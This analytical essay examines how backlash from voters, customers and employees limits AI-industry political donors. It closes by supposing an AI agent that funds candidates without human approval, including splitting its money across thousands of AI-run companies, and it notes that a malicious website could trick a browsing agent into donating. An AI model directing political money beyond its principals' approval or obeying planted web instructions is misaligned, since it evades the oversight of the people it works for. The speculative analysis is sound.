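Many donors have less to fear from customers than Musk did. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the main funders of Leading the Future, run a venture capital firm that sells nothing to the public. The threat of a boycott may restrain companies more than individuals. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) cites the political scientist Adam Bonica's suggestion that companies stay out of elections partly because they fear boycotts and trouble with investors. After the 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, companies spent much less than people expected, and most of the new money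 came from rich individuals.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

A company can face a boycott over political donations its executives make in their own names. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, separately from their gifts to Leading the Future. When the donations became public in early 2026, activists started a campaign called QuitGPT to persuade people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. An organiser says in the interview *Raving Against the Machine* that "the spark was really the Greg Brockman donation". TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the campaign had, by its own count, collected over 17,000 pledges.

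The reaction grew much larger at the end of February, for a different reason. Anthropic had wanted legal guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and OpenAI made a deal instead. According to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, and one-star reviews rose 775%. On March 2, Anthropic's app, Claude, had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

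QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the figure includes people who had only pledged to quit or had posted about the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Lee's figures show that ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than a week earlier, and that its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's.

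The donation gave activists a reason to organise, and they were already organised when people reacted far more strongly to what OpenAI might let the military do with its technology. Nobody has measured how many customers left because of the donation itself, but judging by the 17,000 pledges, it was probably very few.

### Pressure from employees

In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he would not give Leading the Future a second $25 million. The company's employees seem to have influenced his decision more than its customers did. According to Stan's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, employees had criticised his support for the group as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman had already said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

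*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff in its headline and draws on internal messages. On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a public statement about outside political groups. The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), says that the company has never given to a super PAC or a candidate and doesn't direct Leading the Future.

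Some employees also gave money to the other side. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tighter safety rules. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, describe staff donations that matched the politics of OpenAI's main competitor. The plan to pool this money became public in July, after Brockman had told staff his decision, so the donations are better evidence of how strongly people felt than of what changed his mind. They were also small, totaling less than 1% of the $25 million he held back.

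Employees have advantages over voters here. Everybody at OpenAI could find out what the company's president was funding, while most voters never learn who paid for an advert. A skilled AI researcher is expensive to replace and can easily get a job at a rival. He can also complain to his boss without having to weigh his dislike of a candidate's donors against his support for the candidate's party, as a voter might.

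The effect on Leading the Future was modest, since the missing $25 million was less than a fifth of what the network said it had raised. A company can also distance itself publicly from a super PAC while keeping private ties to it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles believe he also picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead it, and neither organisation denied this when asked.

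### Laws against private election grants

Backlash against Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, went further and led to new laws. During the pandemic in 2020, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $400 million to two nonprofits, which passed it on to the public offices that run elections. None of the money paid for campaigning. Most of it went through the Center for Tech and Civic Life, which made grants to roughly 2,500 offices for things like poll workers, protective equipment and machines to process postal ballots.

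Republicans called the money "Zuckerbucks" and argued that it went mainly to Democratic areas and raised turnout there. By 2024, more than two dozen states, most of them run by Republicans, had banned or restricted private money for election offices. Wisconsin voters added a ban to the state constitution in April 2024. Zuckerberg said he would not make such gifts again.

The laws passed although the grants had probably done little for either party. The political scientists Apoorva Lal and Daniel Thompson compared counties that got grants with counties that had similar voting histories. Democratic counties were more likely to apply, but the grants made no noticeable difference to the presidential result. They could rule out a gain of more than about 0.6 points in the Democratic share of a county's vote. Donors can therefore lose a legal freedom because people suspect they influenced an election,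 even if they didn't.

A ban limits donors more than a funding penalty does, because a donor who loses a race can try again but can't legally repeat a banned gift. But these bans arose in unusual circumstances. States can decide what money their own offices accept, while the Supreme Court protects independent spending on adverts. The party that felt wronged also controlled many legislatures. Super PACs help candidates in both parties, so fewer legislators would gain from getting rid of them. The bans also left other routes open, and Meta, the company Zuckerberg runs, has since set up super PACs to influence state elections.

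### Lobbying, inaugural gifts and what legislators do afterwards

Lobbying rarely provokes anything like this. Much of it concerns low-profile details such as definitions, exemptions and deadlines, where business does best, as Culpepper argued. For example, a voter who heard only that New York had passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, would not know that the governor had first got its penalties and reporting requirements softened. Lobbying may not have caused those changes, but a lobbyist who won similar ones would have little to fear from voters.

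Inaugural gifts are more visible but just as hard for voters to punish. Federal law doesn't limit them, and companies can give directly. According to Campaign Legal Center, earlier presidents had voluntarily capped such gifts, and Trump dropped that tradition after the 2024 election. AI industry donors included Meta and Google, which gave $1 million each, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who personally gave the same amount. Trump had already won and can't run for president again, so voters had no way to punish him for accepting the gifts.

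Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry got clear "returns" in influence over policy. The favourable decisions followed the gifts, but Trump had campaigned against AI regulation before he received them, so the timing is weak evidence that the gifts caused the decisions.

There is better evidence that big donors affect what legislators do in office. Babenko and colleagues used a large annual survey of Americans' opinions on specific bills to check how often legislators voted the way people in different income groups wanted. After *Citizens United*, legislators agreed with people in the top three income brackets 2.1 percentage points more often, and with people in the bottom three 4.2 points less often. The shift happened in both parties. It was larger on taxes and spending, and among legislators who relied more on the top 1% of donors.

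Donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Babenko and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when big donors died, since a death ends donations for reasons unrelated to how legislators vote. The link between donors' money and legislators' votes remained, which makes it more plausible that the money influenced the votes. The highest income bracket starts at $150,000, though, so it includes many professionals as well as the very rich. The results show legislators moving towards well-off voters in general, but they don't show that a particular billionaire's donations got him the result he wanted.

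Those roll-call votes and the donations above $200 were public. If voters had heavily punished legislators for following big donors, the shift should have been hard to sustain.

### How a threat works without any spending

A donor can also influence a legislator by being ready to spend against her. This works roughly as follows.

1. The donor puts a large sum into a super PAC and lets people know what it is for. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes one aim of the AI industry's super PACs as defeating lawmakers who push tougher rules.
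2. He attacks one such lawmaker, so that others take the threat seriously. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores.
3. Another legislator, who is thinking of sponsoring a similar bill, asks herself whether it is worth the risk.
4. She drops the bill or weakens it. Nobody buys an advert, so no sponsor line or spending report connects the donor to her decision.

The third step depends on q, the chance that the donor attacks her; L, the votes an attack would lose her; and B, the votes she would gain from the bill. She does better to drop the bill when q × L is greater than B. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of an attack that would lose her 3 points, an expected loss of 1.5 points. If the bill would gain her only half a point, she does better to drop it, even if most voters support it. For AI bills, B is probably small, because few people choose a candidate based on AI policy.

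A donor can use the same money to threaten many legislators at once. A fund of $20 million could pay for four attacks at $5 million each. If 40 legislators defy the donor together, each has a one in ten chance of being attacked, and the expected loss falls to 0.3 points. That is less than the half point each gains by defying the donor, so all 40 should do it. But a legislator who acts alone is almost certain to be attacked, so the threat works best when each legislator expects the others to give in.

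Backlash can weaken the threat indirectly. If voters punished AI-funded attacks, L would fall, and legislators would have less to fear. But they might not know that L had fallen, because campaigns rarely learn how an attack affected a candidate who lost, as Bores did.

The evidence that threats work is suggestive at best. It includes Cox's finding that incumbents respond more to hostile super PACs than to friendly ones, and the strategists' advice to Democrats not to antagonise pro-AI groups. Balles, Matter and Stutzer studied House votes on more than 1,100 bills between 2005 and 2018 and found that interest groups' outside spending was associated with how members voted. They could partly compare the same member at different times, which helps to rule out fixed differences between members as the explanation. But they measured money that groups had spent, not threats to spend it, and a member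 who changes her mind may attract money instead of responding to it.

Threats also fail. In the summer of 2025, Musk vowed to defeat Republicans who voted for Trump's tax and spending bill, and nearly all Republicans in Congress voted for it anyway. Musk's threat was credible because he was the richest man in the world and had just shown how much he would spend. But Trump could threaten them too, and they were evidently more afraid of him.

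A fairly direct test would compare retiring legislators with those seeking re-election. If a new super PAC announces that it will attack supporters of AI regulation, and only the members seeking re-election then talk less about regulation, fear of the attacks is a likely explanation. Nobody seems to have run this test for AI.

Cox and Warshaw (2025), in *Market-Based Campaign Finance Reform*, propose making such threats less frightening by letting candidates buy insurance that pays out when a super PAC spends against them. The payout would fund part of the candidate's defence, so donors would have less reason to attack. Their estimates suggest that insurers could offer this profitably. If it worked, a legislator could defy a donor without needing 39 colleagues to do the same.

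### Public opinion and US AI policy

AI is a good test of whether influence survives public opposition, because most Americans disagree with the industry about regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which over 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a December 2025 Navigator Research poll, support for more regulation was 48 points higher than opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that in early 2026, 81% of voters in ten toss-up House districts wanted guardrails and 8% wanted no regulation. In states with competitive Senate races, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth.

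The AI industry has mainly asked for a single national framework that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. The vote is consistent with the limits of super PAC threats, since no super PAC can punish 99 senators. It also fits Culpepper's argument that business has less influence when the public is paying attention, because by then governors, parents' groups and the press were all following the issue.

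Five months later, Trump signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal funds from them. No legislator had to vote for it. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Schneier on Security overstates the effect when it says the order "neutered" the states. A state's law stays in force unless a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or the state backs off, which a state that fears losing money may well do. In July 2026, according to Stan, AI companies were still asking for a national framework to replace state rules. So the industry had got lawsuits and pressure on the states, but not the lasting override it wanted from Congress.

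Officials can favour light regulation without being influenced by donors. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies down and help China, and many people who have had no contact with lobbyists find this convincing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, people in competitive Senate states agreed by four to one that keeping AI out of enemies' hands should be a priority. Trump dislikes regulation in most industries, including some that gave him nothing. Donors might also have supported him because they already expected this policy.

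The polls also overstate the conflict, because someone who wants "guardrails" may be happy for Congress to set them. The May 2025 survey is harder to reconcile with overriding the states, since it asked about both state and federal regulators. But few of these voters would change their vote over this issue, so a president who ignored them took little risk.

The AI industry didn't need to win over voters to get the executive order. An unpopular policy can go ahead when the public disapproves of it but doesn't make it a priority. However, the gap between opinion and policy isn't enough to determine how much influence the donors had.

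### Where a cap could bind

| Route | Who can push back | What this implies for a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Open election spending | Voters and opponents | Possible where opponents make the donor well known |
| Personal politics of a consumer brand's owner | Customers | Depends on what the donor sells and who buys it |
| Giving by a company's leaders | Employees | Possible while skilled staff are hard to replace |
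| Grants to public offices | Legislatures | A ban can stop it completely |
| Threats of spending | Legislators acting together | Weak, unless attacks lose their effect |
| Lobbying and access | People who follow the issue closely | Weak until the issue becomes prominent |

A donor can move money between these routes. If adverts start to lose him votes, he can keep the super PAC as a threat and spend more on lobbyists, who cost far less than a Senate campaign. Backlash at the polls could then reduce his election spending much more than his influence. He would still lose some influence, because friendly legislators are easier to lobby and politicians would stop fearing a super PAC that never wins.

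The cap therefore probably depends on the decision as well as the amount. A billionaire who wants a moratorium on state AI laws has to persuade a Congress that knows the public is watching, but one who wants a narrower definition of which AI models a law covers may need to persuade only a committee's staff, and most voters will never learn of the request.

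## If AI systems themselves paid for politics

Every donor so far has been a person, or a company that people run. Suppose instead that an AI agent earns $10 million by writing software and trading shares, then announces that it is spending money to back a candidate in a House primary. No person chooses the candidate or approves the payment. The candidate's opponent would certainly bring it up, but it's much less clear how many votes that would change.

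An AI system paying for politics itself differs from Leading the Future, whose donors are people with investments in AI, and from a campaign that uses ordinary donations to pay for a chatbot. The AI's role in this case is also public, so voters can react to it.

### Who the law would treat as the donor

An AI can't legally own the $10 million, because US law treats AI systems as tools or products. A company would have to own it, and the payment would probably work like this:

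1. A company with human owners keeps the money in its account and lets the AI agent decide how to spend it.
2. The agent picks a candidate and has the company pay a super PAC, since companies may not give to federal candidates directly.
3. The super PAC buys adverts and reports the company as its donor.

The AI would not appear in the super PAC's report, so even an AI that wanted voters to know about its donation would have to tell them through a press release, a website or a journalist.

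Foreign nationals may not spend money on US elections or take part in a company's decisions about such spending, so federal election rules already cover who makes the decision as well as who owns the money. No similar rule seems to exist for AI systems, though Congress could write one. A lower court upheld the ban on foreign spending, reasoning that a country may keep people outside its political community out of its elections, and the Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in 2012. A similar argument could support a ban on spending directed by AI. But the company that owned the money could reply that *Citizens United* protects its spending no matter how the decision is made.

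In July 2026, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would run from day to day. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that such a company could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, under state supervision. It would have a single member, a human or another company. On November 19, Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described this as a proposed law.

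If Delaware passes the law without restricting political spending, one of these companies could presumably give to a super PAC like any other company. Its name would then appear in the FEC's records, which is about as close as an AI could get to being a donor itself, though opponents could still blame the human member.

By contrast, at least nine state legislatures have passed or considered laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Kentucky may become the tenth, as Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator, is introducing a bill there (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

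| State | Status of the law against AI personhood |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2 in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Sponsor announced a bill in September 2026 |

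AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports the Tennessee votes. The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

These laws would do little to stop an AI from directing political money. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the Idaho and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. The arrangement above doesn't require that recognition, because the company is the legal donor. Ohio's bill goes further and would deny AI systems the right to own property or manage a company. A state also can't change the federal rules on who may give to candidates for Congress.

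### The nearest real cases

There is no known case of an AI system deciding for itself to fund a candidate, either in a real campaign or in an experiment. The closest is a $50 donation in August 2025. Hodges (2025), in *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, describes asking OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser, to donate to Brown, an Ohio Democrat. The agent searched for Brown's website, found the donation page and clicked the $50 button. It then handed control back to Hodges, who filled in his details and paid with a temporary card.

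Hodges chose the candidate and the amount and supplied the money, so he was the donor and the AI was a tool. He suspected that the agent could have completed the payment without him if he had been logged in to a saved account. He also pointed out that a malicious website might trick an agent into giving to Brown's Republican opponent. An AI donor with $10 million would attract many more such attempts.

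A few people have run for office as stand-ins for an AI, a more direct test of whether voters will accept one in politics. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in western Tokyo, promising to let AI guide the city's policies, and came third with about 4,000 votes. In 2024 Steve Endacott stood for the UK Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make his decisions, and got about 3% of the primary vote.

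These results are weak evidence of how voters would react to an AI donor. Unknown candidates with no party behind them usually get few votes, with or without a chatbot. Voting for an AI to govern is also a much bigger step than voting for an ordinary politician whose adverts an AI paid for.

### Why the backlash could be stronger

An AI has no vote, citizenship or home in the district, which makes it more of an outsider than a billionaire from another state, who is still an American and can vote there. Voters seem to care whether money is local, since in-state money was the only funding fact that still mattered in the governor experiment when people knew the candidates' parties.

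People may also suspect that an AI wants things that are bad for humans. It could have an obvious stake in laws on whether AIs may own property, what work they may do and when people may shut them down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built. Opponents could easily portray a candidate funded by such a system as helping it take over.

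An accusation that AI systems were buying political influence would be more serious than those most donors face. Voters can guess what favour an oil company wants for its money, and they know a future Congress could undo it. It is harder to be confident of either when the donor is an AI that may be smarter than the people regulating it.

Unease about AI also crosses party lines. A Republican who learns that Elon Musk is funding a Republican candidate may be pleased, because he likes Musk. Voters don't yet have that kind of partisan loyalty to an AI system. A candidate funded by one could therefore lose votes among his own supporters, who would otherwise have voted for him.

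Legislators in both parties have opposed giving AI more legal standing. Camuel in Kentucky is a Democrat. Cody Maynard, the Republican who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan for AI-run companies, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

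Some of the lopsided votes are weaker evidence than they look. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment. In Washington, a Republican legislator introduced his bill three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights. The Regulatory Review argues that in most of these states nobody debated AI on its own terms. A vote against rights for rivers doesn't reveal much about how people would treat an AI's donation, and it is easy to vote for such a bill when no AI is asking for anything.

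Concern about AI can hurt a candidate even if it isn't a high priority for voters, but it hurts more if it is. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for an organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing his primary. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. An AI system that made political donations might change that by giving people a specific event to be angry about.

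The last reason is publicity. Most donors avoid a backlash because few voters hear about them, but the first AI to fund a congressional candidate would be in the news everywhere. An opponent wouldn't need to spend months explaining who the donor was, as Democrats did with the Koch brothers. If the penalty were 5 points among voters who had heard about the donor, and half had, the candidate would lose 2.5 points overall, which is more than advertising gains most House candidates. The effect would probably fade, since journalists would give the hundredth AI donor far less attention than the first.

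### Why the backlash could be weaker

Because a company legally owns the money, the candidate can defend himself by saying that the donor is a registered American business, owned by people, that obeyed the same rules as everyone else. Companies already use software to decide whom to lend to and what to buy. Some voters might see an AI that allocates a political budget as another example of this, particularly if a human director approves its choices.

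An AI donor could also support popular causes, or pay for adverts that weren't about AI, as Koltai found the AI industry's super PACs often did. Opponents would find it awkward to attack an AI that put $10 million into a ballot measure for children's hospitals, because they would have to explain what the AI stood to gain.

The money could come from many small donors instead of one big one. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, argues that if AI systems could have legal personhood, owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split one activity among a great many of them (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He is writing about who pays when an AI causes harm, but political donations could be split the same way. Ten thousand AI-run companies that each gave $1,000 would provide $10 million, and each would be too small a donor to be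 worth naming in an attack advert.

This could happen without deception. If companies paid their AIs small amounts for cooperating, as Thornley and MacAskill propose, thousands of AIs could each have a little money. But Zucca points out that many of these entities would run on the same model, so one defect could affect them all. Their political choices might be linked in the same way. If all ten thousand picked the same candidate, an opponent could fairly describe them as one donor. And if one owner had split up the money to disguise its source, the owner could be breaking the federal ban on giving in another person's name.

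People who depend on an AI may find it hard to punish. Tesla lost customers because they could buy another electric car, but a business that had built its operations around an AI system might find switching slow and expensive. This problem, a version of Kulveit and colleagues' worry about consumer choice, applies mostly to boycotts, because people can vote against a candidate and still use the AI that funded the campaign.

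Familiarity might also help, since people who use AI often may come to see a donation from an AI system as odd but harmless. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of a political consultants' association, 61% said they used AI tools a few times a month (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). However, only 1% named AI tools as their most credible source of election information, so using AI for other things has not made people trust it on politics.

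Greenwood's figures also show how little it helps to be open about using AI.

| What a campaign uses AI for | Unacceptable without disclosure | Unacceptable with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A video of an opponent saying something invented | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure reduced disapproval by only 2 to 5 points. The high figures for fake videos mostly reflect a dislike of deception, which an honest AI donor would avoid. The emails are a better guide, and about half of voters objected to AI even for that routine task, which most of them would never notice. Voters' recent experience of AI in politics may not have helped, since 43% told a Scripps News poll that AI adverts had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*).

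### What happens when the campaigner is a chatbot

The most relevant experiment tested AI as a messenger. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK in February and March 2026. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them personally, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to discuss the issue. Half read that they would talk to a human campaigner and half that they would talk to an AI chatbot. The campaign's purpose also varied at random between informing and persuading.

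Participants then gave their reactions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much worse those reactions were, in points.

| Reaction | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse opinion of the organisation responsible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Contact seems less acceptable | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
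| More determined to avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Contact seems to do less good | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Feels more like a threat to freedom of opinion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Less willing to take part | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.23 |

Using a chatbot damaged the organisation's reputation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. In Dowling and Miller's 2012 experiment, interest-group money reduced voting intention by slightly less, about a third of a standard deviation. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because people can think less of an organisation and still vote for its candidate, but the results suggest that the word "AI" can do about as much damage as a phrase like "interest groups".

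Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected an openly persuasive chatbot to provoke a worse reaction than the two penalties added together. They found no sign of this in the US, and in the UK the combination was somewhat less damaging than the sum on four of the six measures. Perhaps people who already dislike a campaign have less room to dislike it more. If the same is true of donations, one from an AI might hurt a candidate with a clean reputation more than one whose other donors are unpopular.

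The reaction also depended on how dangerous people thought AI was. In the US, the damage to the organisation's reputation grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk. US participants averaged 5.15 on that scale. Someone at 3 would penalise the organisation by roughly 0.27 points, about half as much as average. The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't prove that the penalty would shrink if people became less worried. But it suggests that the reaction to an AI donor could strengthen or weaken over the years, depending on how frightening people find AI.

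People in the experiment were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human, even though they thought less of the campaign for using it. People generally react to political money the same way, disapproving of it without changing what they do. But the chatbot was working for a human organisation, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to an AI with its own money and preferences, which is what matters most here.

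Research at Stanford University found a more favourable reaction to AI. *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes experiments in which people were more open to political views they disagreed with when they thought the message came from AI, because they saw AI as more objective. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* adds that these people were also more willing to share the opposing arguments and felt less hostile towards the other side.

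The two sets of results are compatible. The Stanford participants were judging an argument, and an AI with no obvious stake in it may seem neutral. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people to judge a campaign that had used a machine to do a human's job. An AI donor would look more like the second case, and taking a side would cost it some of the apparent neutrality that may have helped the AI in the Stanford study.

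### Accepting an argument and accepting money

AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds in experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm did. The main reason seems to be that AI can produce a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts.

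People don't seem to need to be tricked for this to work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three experiences:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot for the same period
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

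The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

People changed their minds even when they knew an AI was trying to persuade them, which shouldn't have happened if voters rejected anything political that came from an AI. The comparison doesn't show that openness made the AI more persuasive, though. The open chatbot had a whole conversation about the policy, while the covert one could argue only when the policy happened to come up, so many people may have heard very little from it.

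People who are willing to listen to an AI may still be unwilling to vote for a candidate it funds. A listener can judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it, and owes the AI nothing afterwards. A voter who hears about a donation learns only that the AI wanted the candidate to win, and has to guess why and what the candidate might do in return. Someone could ask a chatbot about tax policy every week, find its answers fair, and still be alarmed to learn that it was funding his congressman.

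People also choose whether to talk to a chatbot, whereas adverts reach them unasked. Velez and colleagues argue that, for this reason, experiments overstate the danger of AI persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not shown up in the real world.

An AI donor could combine the two approaches by paying for adverts that invite voters to talk to it. If it backed a ballot measure and each conversation were as effective as the open one in the experiment, it would have to talk to nearly 10% of voters to gain 2 points overall. In Greenwood's poll, 11% of voters had used an AI tool for election information at any time in the 2026 cycle, so reaching that many is possible but ambitious. The effect would also have to last until election day, and the other side's AI would have to stay out of the campaign. Changing votes between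 candidates would be harder, because party loyalty limits the effect of any argument.

If an AI could win votes by talking to people as well as through adverts, it could lose more votes for being an AI and still gain overall. But with each conversation, another voter would learn who was paying.

### An experiment that would measure the difference

Nobody seems to have compared how voters react to human and AI donors. Researchers could test this with an ordinary survey experiment in which each participant chooses between two invented candidates. The candidates' policies, experience and photographs would be the same in every version. One candidate would always have the support of a super PAC with a single $2 million donor, and only the description of that donor would change.

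| Version | What participants read about the donor |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| Billionaire | An investor worth $5 billion gave the money |
| AI company | A company that develops AI gave the money, and its executives chose the candidate |
| AI system | An AI system earned the money and chose the candidate, and no person approved the choice |
| AI system with approval | An AI system earned the money and chose the candidate, and a human trustee approved the choice |

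The difference between the billionaire version and the first version would measure the ordinary funding penalty. If the AI company did worse than the billionaire and the AI system did no worse than the company, people would be reacting to the industry, and it would matter little whether the company or the system held the money. If the AI system did worse than the company, people would be objecting to a machine taking part in politics. The AI system could also do better than the billionaire, perhaps because people thought it was objective or less greedy. The last version would test whether a human signature is enough to reassure people, since the law makes that arrangement the most likely.

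The experiment would have to vary the donor's aim separately from whether the donor is an AI or a billionaire. Some versions would have the donor seek lighter regulation of AI, and others something unrelated, such as more money for children's hospitals. Otherwise people might assume that the AI wanted more freedom for AIs and the billionaire wanted lower taxes, and the experiment would measure what they thought of those policies. Politico's match-ups had this problem.

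Half of the participants should see two candidates from their own party, as in a primary, and half should see one from each party, as in a general election. Any penalty for AI funding would probably be larger in the primary version. If it were just as large in the general election version, that would be strong evidence that voters treat AI money differently from other money, because party labels eliminated nearly every other reaction to funding in the earlier experiment.

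Researchers should also ask participants afterwards who they think really controlled the money. Many would presumably assume that the AI's developer did, even if the description clearly ruled that out. The answers would show how many people had reacted to an AI donor and how many to a company they imagined. They would also be useful in themselves, since voters in a real election would make the same guess.

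The experiment would need about 2,450 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two versions, or roughly 12,000 people in total if everyone made one choice. Chen and colleagues recruited more than that for their tests of AI persuasion. Testing whether the penalty differs between primaries and general elections would take several times as many people, though each participant could judge several pairs of candidates to keep the cost down.

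Researchers should repeat the experiment every year or two with the same wording. An AI donor is a strange idea in 2026, so some of the first reaction would be surprise. If the penalty fell as people got used to AI, an AI could reduce it by waiting before it started giving.
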